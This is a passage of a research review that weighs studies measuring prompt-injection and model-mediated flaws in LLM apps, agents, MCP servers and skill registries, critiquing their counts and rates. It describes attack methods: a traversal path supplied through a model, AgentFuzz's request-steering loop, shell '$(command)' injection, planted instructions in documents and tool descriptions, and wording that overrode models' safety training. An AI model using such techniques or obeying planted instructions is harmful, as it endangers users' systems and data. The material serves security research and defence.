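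The paper also reports that hardening the prompt made Llama more vulnerable to planted reviews, with the attack's success rate rising from six in ten to ten in ten. But the researchers also changed the review, adding a false notice that the internal address was now on the approved list. The better attack, rather than the stricter prompt, may have caused the increase.

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian also tried techniques similar to those in the prompt-to-SQL study, without success on the newer models. This suggests that the rates for GPT-3.5 are out of date, but it doesn't show that database chatbots are now safe. The researchers didn't try to improve the failed prompts, which can make a large difference, as it did with GPT-4. The attacks on LangChain's standard prompt also didn't depend on tricks. A request for everyone's contact details may be proper in an internal company tool, and a model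 can't determine whether it is unless the application gives it the user's permissions.

### Whether the frameworks have become safer

Eight of the 11 framework teams answered LLMSmith's vulnerability reports within a day or two, but the fixes often took much longer. Response times varied more among application developers, some of whom added protections within two hours, while seven reports had received no reply by publication.

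LangChain, LlamaIndex and the hosting platform Streamlit started warning developers about functions that execute code. These warnings help developers who read them but don't change how the functions work. LlamaIndex also patched its flaw, but the researchers bypassed the patch through another company's library. Even an effective patch protects an application only if its developers install it.

Database access shows a similar pattern. *Words Become SQL* (Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues, 2025) says that frameworks often execute whatever SQL the model produces. The paper cites CVEs from 2024 and 2025 and notes cases where attackers could bypass the restrictions on supposedly read-only tools. The documented improvements are thus warnings and individual patches, not a general switch to isolating generated code or restricting database access by default.

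Pedro and colleagues also say that public reports of attackers destroying a customer's database this way remain rare. They attribute this to limited disclosure and to how new such systems are. Another possible reason is that few attackers have tried, since many of the exposed applications are small and hold little worth stealing.

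## Source-code scans and fuzzing of open-source repositories

Attacking running applications is slow, and LLMSmith's live tests covered only 51. A program that reads source code can check thousands of projects without running them. He et al. scanned 4,772 open-source repositories with TaintP2X and reported possible flaws in 75, or 1.6%. Maintainers had confirmed seven flaws when the paper appeared. Fuzzing, which runs a program on many automatically generated inputs, has found flaws in a much higher share of projects. One fuzzer found new flaws in 14 of 20 popular AI agents.

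### How TaintP2X follows a model's reply

TaintP2X is built on Pysa, an open-source tool that tracks how data moves through Python programs. Pysa needs a list of sources and a list of sinks. He and colleagues supplied both and added a language model, DeepSeek-V3, to make the judgements that data tracking can't. A scan has four steps:

1. **Find the sources.** The team listed 97 functions that return a model's reply, 49 from model providers such as OpenAI and 48 from libraries such as LangChain. Developers often wrap these in functions of their own, so DeepSeek-V3 reads the code around each call and adds any wrappers to the list.
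2. **Find the sinks.** The list has 236 functions that do things like run code, query a database, open a file or send a network request.
3. **Connect them.** The scanner works forward from the sources and backward from the sinks, and keeps the routes that meet.
4. **Discard false alarms.** DeepSeek-V3 drops a route if no outsider can influence the prompt, or if the code checks the reply adequately on the way.

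The last step is the least certain. For example, the scanner counts a function's parameters as user-controlled, but a parameter may only ever carry text that the developer wrote. It is also hard to judge whether a program's safety checks are sufficient. AnyNode, an add-on for the image-generation program ComfyUI, blocks a list of dangerous Python commands before it runs generated code. The list left out one way of opening files, and the team used that method to create a file on the host machine.

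### A file path checked too early

The other case study is gpt-engineer, a tool that edits a software project on request. The user describes a change, and the model replies with the files to edit and the new text. The program is supposed to edit only files inside a working folder, `/tmp/repo/`, so it checks that every path starts with that folder's name.

An attacker can get the model to return this path:

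`/tmp/repo/../../root/hacked.txt`

The path `/tmp/repo/../../root/hacked.txt` passes the check because it starts with the right folder. But the operating system goes up one folder for each `..`, first to `/tmp` and then to the top of the disk, so the program writes to `/root/hacked.txt`. The researchers created that file this way in their test. The program should have normalised the path (worked out its real destination) before checking it.

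The mistake resembles the conventional flaw in the spreadsheet application's upload page, but it is model-mediated because the model must supply the path. Its severity depends on who controls the prompt. Someone who runs gpt-engineer on their own computer gains little by attacking it. An outsider would need access to a copy hosted as a service, or a way to plant text in the files the model reads. Source code rarely shows which situation applies.

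### From 41,266 repositories to seven confirmed flaws

He and colleagues started with GitHub repositories that contained both a connection to a model and a sensitive function:

| Stage | Count | Share of scanned repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Repositories collected | 41,266 | |
| Repositories with at least 50 stars, scanned | 4,772 | 100% |
| Repositories with a reported path | 75 (101 paths) | 1.6% |
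| Reports sent to maintainers | 40 | |
| Flaws confirmed by maintainers | 7 | At most 0.15% |
| Flaws fixed | 5 | At most 0.10% |

The last two shares are maximums because one repository could have several of the confirmed flaws. Of the 101 paths, 74 lead to functions that run code or commands, 15 to file operations, nine to network requests, two to email and one to a database query. Every path starts with a model's reply, so the 1.6% excludes conventional flaws.

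It also excludes many applications. The scanner reads only Python, and the star threshold removed almost nine in ten repositories. An application that only displays text was unlikely to be collected, since it may have no sensitive function. The share of all LLM-integrated applications with such a flaw could therefore be lower than 1.6%, unless little-known projects have it much more often than popular ones.

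Maintainers confirmed only 7 of 40 reports (17.5%), but the other 33 may still be valid. The paper doesn't give separate counts for reports that maintainers disputed and reports they never answered. In *Security Debt in LLM Agent Applications*, Shen, Dai and colleagues studied 221 known vulnerabilities in 50 agent applications and grouped ignored and disputed reports under "No Response". They also note that developers fix some flaws silently, without an entry in any vulnerability database.

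He and colleagues held back the rest of their findings mainly because an advisory or the project's documentation already covered the problem, the harm was small, or the code was only a test or demonstration. The flaws already covered are real but not new, and the others may be real paths that pose little risk. The 0.15% is therefore a minimum for true flaws. The 17.5% can't be applied to the unreported paths, because the team chose to report the paths it was most confident about.

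### What the scanner misses and what it gets wrong

The team collected 35 publicly known flaws to measure recall, the share of real flaws that a tool finds. TaintP2X found 27, or 77%, with a 95% interval of 61% to 88%. LLMSmith found 17, and the fuzzer AgentFuzz found seven.

This comparison makes TaintP2X look better than it is. Of the 22 code injection flaws, TaintP2X found 18 and LLMSmith found 17. The other 13 flaws were of types that LLMSmith doesn't look for. AgentFuzz couldn't analyse 23 of the 35 flaws. Of the 12 it could, it found seven and TaintP2X found ten, and together they found all 12. More than half of the 35 flaws are in LangChain or LlamaIndex, which are frameworks, so recall on ordinary applications might be different.

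The team measured precision, the share of reports that are true, while switching on the scanner's parts one at a time. With all parts on, 78 of 114 reports (68%) were true. Some false alarms came from functions that resembled calls to a model. Others came from sinks that were harmless as the program used them, or from checks that operate only at run time.

The same experiment has a problem. Each row below sorts the same 263 candidates into true and false, so the number of real flaws should be constant:

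| Parts switched on | Reported | True | False | Real flaws missed | Real flaws implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data tracking, including wrappers | 263 | 95 | 168 | Not given | 95 |
| Also the review of each path | 132 | 85 | 47 | 0 | 85 |
| Also the check on who controls the prompt | 114 | 78 | 36 | 4 | 82 |

The path-by-path review removed ten real flaws, but the paper lists no misses for that step. If the candidates contained 95 real flaws, the complete scanner missed 17 of them rather than four. The 68% precision doesn't change with that total, but it is accurate only if the team correctly judged the 78 reports it counted as real flaws. The paper also doesn't explain why this table has 114 reports when the main results have 101 paths.

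Even so, these figures allow a rough correction of the 1.6%. If 68% of the 75 flagged repositories have a real flaw, and the scanner finds 77% of such repositories, then:

75 × 0.68 ÷ 0.77 ≈ 66 repositories, or 1.4%

The two errors nearly cancel out. The result is approximate because the rates come from different samples and describe individual flaws rather than repositories.

### Newer scans with higher rates

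Several of the same researchers later built a scanner for agents, described in *AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026). Frameworks let developers give an agent a tool with a single line of code, which ordinary data tracking may not recognise as a connection between the two. The scanner covers 143 such constructs from five frameworks. It flagged 238 of 5,399 agent programs (4.4%), almost three times TaintP2X's rate.

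Much of the difference comes from the choice of sinks. In 129 of the 238 programs, the agent could send something to the outside world, such as an email, but TaintP2X reported only two email paths. The remaining 109 programs are 2.0% of the total, close to the older result. The populations also differ, since every program in the newer scan used an agent framework.

Two of the researchers checked 100 of AgentFlow's reports and judged 73 true. In 25 of the 27 false ones, the path existed but the action at the end seemed harmless, and 13 of these only read local files. TaintP2X's list of flaws includes unauthorised file reading, so some of those 13 could count as vulnerabilities in that study.

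The researchers also checked 100 unflagged agents with powerful tools and found nine missed risks. If such agents greatly outnumber flagged ones, which seems likely, the scanner could be missing more flaws than it finds.

*AgentFlow* reports no confirmations from maintainers, and neither does the abstract of *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026), by much of the same team, although it uses the word "confirmed". That study's scanner looked for GitHub workflows that pass outsiders' comments or code changes to an AI agent. It flagged 519 of 13,392 workflows, and the researchers judged 496 of those exploitable under their own assumptions about the attacker (3.7% of all workflows, for a precision of 95.6%). TaintP2X's seven confirmations meet a stricter standard, because they came from people with no stake in the scanner's success.

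### How AgentFuzz steers an agent toward a flaw

*Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces AgentFuzz, developed by a different group from the teams behind HouYi, LLMSmith and AIShellJack. AgentFuzz first scans the code for sinks, then runs the agent and tries to reach each sink with a written request.

The paper's main example is a real agent with three tools. One of them searches documents after checking the user's permissions. If the search text contains `source_doc`, the tool runs whatever follows the colon as Python code. A scanner has trouble here because the program only says "run the chosen tool", and the model chooses the tool while the program is running. AgentFuzz proceeds as follows:

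1. It traces the calls that lead to the sink and collects the names of the functions and classes. A language model guesses from the names what the tool is for and writes a suitable request.
2. It sends the request to the agent and records which code runs. A request to find documents about agents, for instance, might trigger the ordinary search tool instead.
3. It rewrites the request. If the agent chose the wrong tool, a language model changes the wording, here by asking for a permission check. If the agent chose the right tool but the text failed a condition, a constraint solver works out what the text must contain, here `source_doc:`.
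4. It inserts a harmless command, such as `print(1)`, and monitors the sink to see whether the command arrives.

AgentFuzz builds up many requests for each sink and has to choose which to rewrite next. It gives each one a score:

score = 0.5 × similarity + 0.5 ÷ distance − penalty

Similarity is a language model's rating, from 0 to 10, of how closely the code that ran matches the purpose of the target. Distance is the number of steps left to the sink. To keep AgentFuzz from getting stuck, the penalty grows each time it picks the same request or route. With these weights, similarity can add five points, but distance usually adds no more than half a point. Distance also seems to help little by itself. AgentFuzz found 34 flaws with the full score, 27 without similarity, and 26 when it picked requests at random.

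### Results on 20 popular agents

The AgentFuzz study tested 20 open-source agents, each with a web service and at least 1,000 stars. The agents contained 828 calls to sensitive functions. AgentFuzz reported 34 new flaws in 14 of the agents, and all 34 were real. On the same agents, LLMSmith's scanner found ten of these flaws and raised 332 false alarms. AgentFuzz's CVE count is 23 in the paper's abstract and table of agents, but 27 in the section on exploitability.

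A model that runs a harmless `print(1)` might still refuse a more obviously malicious request, so the researchers replaced the test commands with malicious ones by hand. All 34 attacks worked. Fourteen needed extra wording to override the model's instructions or safety training, and five needed a way around restrictions on the code. Microsoft's TaskWeaver, one of the agents, relied on a sentence in its prompt telling the model to reject risky requests.

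The 14 out of 20 is a count of agents with new flaws. The other six include PandasAI and Vanna, which both already had CVEs for running generated code, so finding nothing new in an agent doesn't mean it has always been safe. The result also depends on the type of flaw. Two later fuzzers tested 20 popular open-source agents each:

| Fuzzer | What it looks for | Agents affected | Flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
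| AgentFuzz | One request that reaches a sink | 14 of 20 | 34 |
| AgentDoS | Requests that exhaust the server's resources | 16 of 20 | 36 |
| ChainFuzzer | Unsafe actions, including sequences of tools | 19 of 20 | 365 |

AgentDoS, described in *Autonomy Comes with Costs*, had led to 15 CVEs. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) tested many of the same agents as AgentFuzz and found 365 flaws, about ten times AgentFuzz's 34, but the two totals don't count the same thing. Of ChainFuzzer's 365 flaws, 302 require an agent to use several tools in a row. For example, an agent might search the web for a software patch, download it, save it and run it, which is dangerous only as a sequence. The 365 flaws involve at most 199 tools with a sensitive function, so many of them share an endpoint, and one repair could remove several.

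### What running an agent proves and what it leaves out

Unlike a scan, a successful run shows that the model will choose the right tool and write the necessary text, that the program's own checks don't stop it, and that the command reaches the sink. It also gives the maintainer something to reproduce, which probably makes a report harder to dismiss. Framework developers confirmed 17 of the 20 flaws that LLMSmith's team reported, and at least 23 of AgentFuzz's 34 have CVEs, whereas TaintP2X's reports had a confirmation rate of 17.5%. These figures are only loosely comparable, because a CVE isn't the same as a maintainer's confirmation and the teams sent reports to different kinds of projects.

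The proof applies only to the copy that the researchers ran. AgentFuzz's tests used GPT-4o, and another model might refuse the same request. A company could also run the agent in a container with nothing else valuable inside, although Liu and colleagues point out that an attacker there could still steal the company's paid API key for the model.

AgentFuzz can also miss real flaws because it stops testing each sink after five minutes. It uses one request at a time, so it misses attacks that store a command in one message and trigger it in the next. The team checked 83 of the sinks where AgentFuzz had found nothing. An attacker couldn't control the input in 78 of them, four had effective checks, and one had a real flaw of this two-message kind. At that rate, AgentFuzz would have missed about ten flaws across all the agents, for a recall of roughly 77%. That is far below the paper's 97%, which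 comes from a list of 35 flaws that included the 34 AgentFuzz found. However, the lower estimate is based on a single missed flaw, so the true number of misses could plausibly be anywhere from two to about 50.

An application that won't build gives no result. It may need an old library, a paid account or a database that nobody has documented. A study that drops such projects describes only software that is easy to install, and one that counts them as safe understates how common vulnerabilities are. TaintP2X's comparison similarly counted 23 flaws as misses for AgentFuzz because AgentFuzz couldn't analyse them.

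Setup is also the main obstacle to fuzzing thousands of projects, since AgentFuzz's researchers prepared each agent by hand. AgentFuzz needed an average of 3.45 CPU hours and at most $6.90 in model fees per agent. At that rate, all 4,772 repositories in the TaintP2X scan would take about 16,500 CPU hours and cost up to $33,000, which a large laboratory could afford. Wang and colleagues suggest scanning first and then fuzzing the paths that the scanner finds. For TaintP2X's 75 flagged repositories, that would take about 260 CPU hours and 75 manual installations. Working attacks would replace most of the guesswork about the unconfirmed reports, but this approach would not find flaws that the scanner missed.

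## Surveys of agent tool servers and skill registries

AgentFuzz and the later fuzzers tested agents together with their built-in tools. Many agents can now also load tools and instructions written by third parties, so an agent that passed every test can become vulnerable when its user installs an add-on. Researchers have begun to survey the two main kinds of add-on, MCP servers and agent skills.

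An MCP server gives the model a written description of each tool and rules for its inputs. Some servers run on the user's computer, where outsiders can't contact them directly, while others are on the internet. If a skill includes scripts, the agent runs them on the user's computer with the user's permissions.

An add-on can be dangerous because its author is malicious or made a mistake. A malicious skill might send the user's passwords to its author. A vulnerable skill works as its author intended until someone exploits a flaw in it, for example through a web page that the agent reads. Researchers identify malicious add-ons by signs of intent, such as disguised code, and vulnerable ones by unprotected paths from a source to a sink. A registry should remove the malicious ones and get the vulnerable ones repaired, yet several surveys combine both in one percentage.

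### MCP servers on the internet

Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, searched for MCP servers on the public internet four times between July 15 and July 24, 2026. The searches used eleven sources, including certificate records, software registries and internet scanners. Padilla confirmed 640 different servers by sending each candidate the protocol's opening message and checking the reply. The scanning company Censys had counted about 21,000 MCP servers in May, so the 640 are a small sample, and nobody knows how typical they are.

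A program called Corvus then tested 414 of the servers while they were running. The others refused the tests, gave malformed replies or had gone offline. These are the automatic findings:

| Finding | Servers | Share of 414 |
|---|---|---|
| No OAuth login | 380 | 91.8% |
| Accepts malformed protocol messages | 52 | 12.6% |
| Signs of malicious tool descriptions | 47 | 11.4% |
| Command or SQL injection | 38 | 9.2% |
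| Accepts inputs that break a tool's own rules | 31 | 7.5% |
| Server-side request forgery | 29 | 7.0% |
| Manipulated file or resource addresses | 24 | 5.8% |
| Prompt injection through tool output | 22 | 5.3% |
| Exposed access tokens | 18 | 4.3% |
| Signs of supply-chain risk | 14 | 3.4% |

The 91.8% is the share of servers without OAuth, a standard way to grant a program limited access to an account, but some of those servers may still require a secret key. Padilla counted servers that let anyone use their tools without credentials in only one search, the third, and found 106 out of 464 (23%). Padilla also states that all testing was on servers with no authentication requirement, which is hard to reconcile with the 23%. If that statement is true, the audited servers were selected for the weakness that the 91.8% measures.

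Most rows count accidental flaws, but the row on tool descriptions counts signs of malice, such as a description that tells the model to ignore its instructions. All the counts are of servers that the detectors flagged. Padilla had not yet measured the detectors' accuracy and advises readers to treat the counts as estimates.

After checking the strongest findings by hand, Padilla filed advisories for 68 vulnerabilities, of which 19 were public when the paper appeared. Even if each was on a different server, they would affect only 16% of the audited servers. In one case, a document-search tool put the user's text directly into a database query, and a standard SQL injection string produced a much larger reply than usual.

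Another case is less convincing. Padilla asked a server's web-fetching tool for an internal address where Amazon's cloud keeps access credentials. The reply took 11.9 seconds instead of the usual 0.3, and Padilla treated the delay as proof that the server could reach the address. The delay suggests that the server tried to connect, but a failed connection can also take a long time.

Corvus sent requests directly to the servers, without a model, so the injection and request-forgery flaws it found are conventional. MCP increases the danger by making it easy to put a database or a command shell online.

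The population of servers also changed quickly. Of the 464 servers in the third search, 193 (41.6%) had disappeared three days later, including only 9 of the 41 rated critical. The share of servers rated critical rose from 9% to 12% between the two searches, largely because lower-risk servers went offline.

### Code scans and known flaws

Source-code scans give a much higher rate. Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues (*MCP-in-SoS*, 2026) scanned 222 open-source Python MCP servers, each with more than 100 GitHub stars. Their tools flagged at least one weakness in 191 of them (86.0%). The team scanned for coding weaknesses rather than malicious code, and excluded deliberately vulnerable servers.

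The tools produced 15,962 findings, about 84 for each flagged server. Missing authorisation made up 30% of them, exposure of sensitive information 16% and missing authentication 15%. Many of these may be harmless, since a server that runs only on its user's computer may not need a login. The team used a language model to write 54 of the search rules and revised them until they ran without errors, but this doesn't show that the rules find real flaws. The reports to the servers' owners included working examples of attacks, but the paper doesn't give the number of confirmed findings.

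Kumar and colleagues also rated 66% of the flagged servers as high or very high risk. They calculated these ratings from general information about each type of weakness and scaled them between the lowest and highest scores in the sample. A "very high" rating is therefore relative to the other servers and is little indication of how easily someone could attack that server.

In *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) examined the tool descriptions of 100 popular server projects. They separately collected 53 previously reported vulnerabilities (35 from the NVD and 18 from GitHub issues) in 45 servers, so the 53 don't give a vulnerability rate for the 100 projects. All 53 are accidental flaws, and 43 involve untrusted input reaching a sensitive operation. Command injection accounts for 27.

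The reports show what happens after someone finds a flaw:

| Outcome | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| Maintainer treated it as a priority and issued a fix | 33 |
| Maintainer issued a fix with low priority | 8 |
| Maintainer replied but didn't fix it | 9 |
| No response | 3 |

The 41 fixes took 37 days on average, and 4 of them left the flaw exploitable. The 12 unfixed flaws had been public for an average of 92 days when data collection ended. The 77% fix rate isn't comparable to the 7 confirmations from 40 reports in the TaintP2X study, since the MCP flaws were already in public records, often because a maintainer had accepted them.

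Shi and colleagues also tried a defence that doesn't change the server's code. They added security warnings to the tool descriptions and told the model to reconsider each call. On GPT-4o, this cut successful attacks from 64% of 792 test cases to one. When the warnings described the wrong kind of flaw, only four attacks succeeded, so general caution may explain most of the effect. The team didn't measure how often this caution blocks legitimate requests. The defence also does nothing against an attacker who contacts the server directly, as Corvus did.

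### The January 2026 survey of skills

*Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the first large survey of skills. Several members of the team had also worked on HouYi. The team collected skills from two marketplaces in December 2025 and kept 31,132 after removing duplicates, very short skills and those not in English.

Their detector, SkillScan, works in two stages. First, one scanner searches for risky code and phrases, such as commands that need administrator rights, while a set of language filters searches for planted instructions, passwords and disguised text. Skills flagged by either become candidates. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then reads each candidate and judges whether it is vulnerable. The first stage produced 12,847 candidates, and the second judged 8,126 of them vulnerable, which gives the headline rate of 26.1% of all skills scanned.

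To validate SkillScan, two researchers labelled 200 other skills without seeing its results and judged 63 vulnerable. SkillScan flagged 60, of which 52 were correct, giving a precision of 86.7% and a recall of 82.5%. The paper gives margins of about five points for both figures, which would be correct only if each figure were based on all 200 skills. Precision is based on the 60 flagged skills, giving a 95% interval of 76% to 93%, and recall is based on the 63 vulnerable skills, giving an interval of 71% to 90%.

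The researchers also used the same list of 14 risky patterns as SkillScan. The validation shows that the tool applies the list fairly well, but not that everything on the list is a vulnerability. The results by severity show how much this matters:

| Most serious pattern | Skills | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1,619 | 5.2% | Disguised code, collection of passwords |
| Medium | 2,522 | 8.1% | Sending data to an outside address |
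| Low | 3,985 | 12.8% | Software libraries without fixed versions |

The 26.1% thus includes malicious skills, accidentally vulnerable ones and some that only follow poor practice. The low-severity group makes up 49% of the flagged skills, although the paper calls it the majority. When the team reviewed the 87 riskiest skills by hand, only 23 showed clear signs of malice, so even the high-severity skills, which the paper describes as likely malicious, may not all be malicious. In a separate pilot, the team ran 25 skills that SkillScan had flagged with high confidence, and 72% behaved in an exploitable way.

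Security-testing skills are an extreme case. SkillScan flagged 67.4% of them, but about two thirds of the flagged skills the team reviewed appeared to be legitimate tools. Legitimate security testing can require behavior that a scanner may flag, such as reading passwords.

Skills with scripts had a vulnerability rate of 40.6%, compared with 24.2% for those with instructions only, so they were 1.7 times as likely to be vulnerable. The abstract describes them as 2.12 times more likely to be vulnerable, but 2.12 is the odds ratio.

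### When scanners disagree

ClawHub, the largest public skill registry, shows results from three scanners: one based on a language model, one that analyses code, and VirusTotal, which collects verdicts from many antivirus products. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) compared the results for the 61,990 skills that all three had covered by June 2026. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 skills, but all three flagged only 446. The scanners disagreed on the other 23,702, or 38% of the skills compared.

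Most of these flags indicate only a weak suspicion of malice. The language-model scanner labelled 22,862 skills "suspicious" and one "malicious". VirusTotal labelled 4,643 suspicious and 210 malicious. A study could report that 39% of ClawHub is suspicious if it requires one flag, or 0.7% if it requires three.

Disagreement alone doesn't show which scanner is wrong, since each one looks for different things. So Xiong and Zhang had two people review 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. They drew these from 276 skills whose files they could match exactly to the scanned version. After weighting the sample to represent all 276, they got these results:

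| Scanner | Share of its flags that reviewers agreed with | Share of reviewers' flags that it found |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 67% | 61% |
| Code analysis | 75% | 22% |
| VirusTotal | 51% | 25% |

The reviewers flagged 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged. But they were judging whether a skill needed human review, which is a much lower bar than whether it was malicious. The 276 skills also had to be unchanged since March, so the results may not apply to the rest of the registry.

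Three studies put the ClawHub registry at 18,412, 33,399 and 48,682 skills in March 2026. The registry was growing fast that month, which explains part of the gap. Differences in how the studies counted skills may explain the rest.

### How the surrounding project changes a verdict

Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) collected 238,180 skills from three marketplaces and GitHub for *Context Matters*. The marketplaces' own scanners flagged 46.8% of skills on ClawHub, 23% on Skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory as potentially malicious.

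The team suspected that many of the flags were false alarms because scanners examine each skill in isolation. For example, a skill that reads cloud passwords may look as if it is stealing them, but make sense as part of a project for managing cloud servers. The researchers examined 2,887 pairs of a flagged skill and a GitHub project, checking whether the skill matched the project's documentation and code and considering the project's age, activity, size and popularity. Only 15 pairs, or 0.52%, remained suspicious.

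The 0.52% is a share of flagged combinations, not of all skills. It may also be too low, because an attacker can build a project that matches a malicious skill. A good project is evidence against malice but little evidence against accidental flaws, which respectable projects have too. Those 2,887 checks therefore don't provide a rate for vulnerable skills.

*Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) describes a campaign, ClawHavoc, that got 1,184 malicious skills onto ClawHub despite its checks. On the paper's benchmark of malicious skills, existing detection methods missed up to 89%. However, one of the paper's detailed examples is a skill that passes along search terms and post titles without checking them, which could be an honest developer's mistake.

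A harmless skill can also become malicious later, a risk that a scan of its original files would not reveal. Holzbauer and colleagues found seven abandoned GitHub repositories that an attacker could take over. Marketplaces still listed 121 skills from these repositories, including one with more than 1,000 installations.

### The November 2026 census of accidental flaws

*Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is the study that best separates malice from mistakes. It counts only accidental flaws, across all 48,682 skills in a March 2026 copy of ClawHub. Its threat model has an honest skill author, an honest user, and an attacker who controls only a web page, document or email that the agent reads. Attacks on a skill's own code are therefore model-mediated, because the agent has to pass the attacker's text to the skill.

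One of the vulnerable skills sends parts of an e-book to a model, which writes a Python function to find the chapters. The skill then runs the function without restrictions. An attacker who hides an instruction in the book can get the model to add malicious code to the function.

The team treated a skill as malware if it had at least two of eight warning signs, such as disguised code or an unexplained data transfer. None of the skills they confirmed as having vulnerable code met that threshold. They found one malicious skill among the false alarms, and ClawHub removed it.

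Automatic tools flagged possible flaws, people reviewed them, and the team tried to exploit 40 cases in a sandbox:

| Risk | Skills flagged | Reviewed by hand | Confirmed | Exploited in the sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill's own code can run an attacker's commands | 848 | 848 | 315 | 21 of 22 |
| Library with a known CVE | 1,555 | 1,419 | 47 | 0 of 14 |
| Skill prints a password or key where the model can read it | 2,511 | 433 | 22 | 3 of 4 |
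| Instructions to download and immediately run a script | 727 | 727 | 445 | Not tested |

The 315 skills with vulnerable code are 0.65% of the registry, a figure that depends partly on judgement. A second reviewer labelled all 848 cases and agreed only moderately well with the first, mainly because it was often unclear whether the agent or the person installing the skill controlled a setting. In the sandbox, 21 of 22 cases were exploited successfully, and the only failure was the one SQL injection. The team didn't choose these cases at random, so the results show that such flaws are often exploitable but don't give an exploitation rate for the other confirmed skills.

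Library version numbers alone are an unreliable measure of vulnerability. Among skills whose library versions the tools could determine, 49.6% used a version with a known CVE, but an attacker's text could reach the vulnerable function in only 47 of the flagged skills (3%). Five skill authors also inflated the number of flagged versions by including long lists of everything installed on their computers. These lists supplied 86% of the vulnerable Python library versions that authors had specified exactly.

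### What the screen missed

The team also searched the code that its first filter had discarded and reviewed 90 possible flaws. It estimated that the filter had missed about 39 vulnerable skills, with a range of 24 to 64, which implies a recall of about 89%. Nearly all the misses occurred because the filter ignored two types of JavaScript file. Including those files added 32 confirmed vulnerable skills, for a total of 347, or 0.7% of the registry. A partial check of shell scripts found eight more. The estimate doesn't cover skills that passed the filter but had flaws the later analysis missed, so the true number could be higher.

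### What a live agent exploited

The team also randomly sampled 200 of the 848 flagged skills, excluding those already in the sandbox tests, and gave them to an agent running on GPT-4o-mini. They planted an attack in the content the agent read. The attack succeeded with 97 of the skills (48.5%), but the skill was not the cause in 95 of those cases.

The agent started each skill through a shell, a program that runs text commands. If an attacker gives `$(command)` as a destination city, the shell runs the command inside the parentheses before it starts the skill. The attack works even if the skill itself is secure. The 97 skills included 56 that reviewers had already dismissed as false alarms.

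To separate the two kinds of attack, the researchers repeated the 97 successful ones with a tool that starts programs without a shell. Only ten still worked, all on skills the reviewers had confirmed as vulnerable. So 5% of the sample had an exploitable flaw in the skill itself, with a 95% interval of 3% to 9%. If that rate holds for all 848 flagged skills, about 42 have such a flaw, or 0.09% of the registry. The real number may be higher, because another 18 attacks reached the dangerous code and failed only because a library was missing.

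Li and colleagues recommend that agents start skills without a shell, which would stop most of these attacks without any change to the skills. Six months after the March copy, skill authors had removed or upgraded the vulnerable library in only 1.7% of the cases that the team could recheck, although 55% of the affected skills had a new version. The team confirmed a vulnerable library, vulnerable code or a leaked credential in 381 skills, which together had about 529,000 downloads. Of these skills, 83% were still on ClawHub. The team reported the confirmed flaws to the registry's operators and urged registries to publish advisories for the skills still available.

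## What CVE and advisory records contain

The studies described so far searched for new flaws in products, code and add-ons. Other researchers have studied the records of flaws already reported to CVE and advisory databases. A record is usually better evidence than a scanner's flag, since someone has described the flaw in detail and the maintainer has often fixed it. But a flaw gets into the databases only if someone finds it, reports it and gets the report accepted.

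Most records about AI software describe ordinary programming mistakes. Studies put the share in which a language model has to act at about 1% to 35%, depending mostly on which records each study starts with.

### The 41 model-mediated flaws in LiLCVE

Ma and colleagues built a dataset called LiLCVE to find out how many recorded flaws are model-mediated. They call such flaws "LLM-in-the-loop" vulnerabilities. They searched the NVD, GitHub's advisory database and OSV for the 230 open-source components listed by huntr, a bug bounty site for AI software. They found 3,790 entries, or 2,888 after merging duplicates.

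Five researchers then independently labelled every record by whether the attack works only if the model acts. They settled disagreements by discussion and left unclear cases out of the model-mediated group.

They judged 2,772 of the records (96%) unrelated to LLMs. Another 75 concerned LLM software but did not need the model, such as a flaw in the chat interface Open WebUI that let ordinary requests write files where they shouldn't. The remaining 41, or 1.4%, were model-mediated:

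| What the model does | Flaws | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Writes code or an expression that the program runs | 20 | LangChain's tool for solving maths problems |
| Writes a database query | 7 | LlamaIndex, where a generated query could create files |
| Chooses a tool or its inputs | 7 | An MCP server called mcp-markdownify-server |
| Writes text that a page displays unsafely | 4 | The chat interface ChuanhuChatGPT |
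| Writes text that other code parses unsafely | 3 | vLLM, a program for running models |

The true number of such CVEs is probably well above 41. The LLMSmith and AgentFuzz teams alone obtained at least 36 between them, mostly for flaws of this kind, and LiLCVE covers only components on huntr's list.

The 1.4% figure (41 of 2,888 flaws) is also easy to misread. Huntr's list includes deep learning frameworks and general computing software, so most of the flaws are not in LLM-integrated applications. The 41 flaws make up 35% of the 116 records that concern LLM software.

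Ma and colleagues report an even lower share for an earlier dataset, in which 11 of 1,229 library flaws (0.9%) needed a language model. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (Ma, Quan and colleagues, 2025) describes that dataset, which some of the same researchers built. They took 3,859 applications from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and programs, and listed the software libraries each one installs, along with the libraries those need. They then copied the CVEs for all of these libraries from OSV. Some of the flaws date from 2008. General-purpose libraries rarely have flaws that need a language model, so the 0.9% shows little about the applications themselves.

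### GitHub's advisories

*LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) searched GitHub's advisory database for terms such as "llm", "openai" and "langchain", and found 295 advisories published between January 2025 and January 2026. The most common weakness was code injection (24 cases), followed by command injection and unsafe deserialisation, in which a program runs code hidden in a file it loads (22 each). The researchers found no new type of coding mistake specific to LLM software.

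The search had also picked up 35 advisories for packages that have little to do with LLMs. The team set these aside and drew 100 at random from the other 260. Two researchers labelled them with OWASP's ten risk categories for LLM applications:

| OWASP category | Advisories out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Supply chain | 44 |
| Excessive agency (too much power to act) | 20 |
| Prompt injection | 18 |
| Disclosure of sensitive information | 17 |
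| Unbounded consumption of resources | 17 |
| Improper output handling | 12 |
| Data and model poisoning | 7 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 1 |
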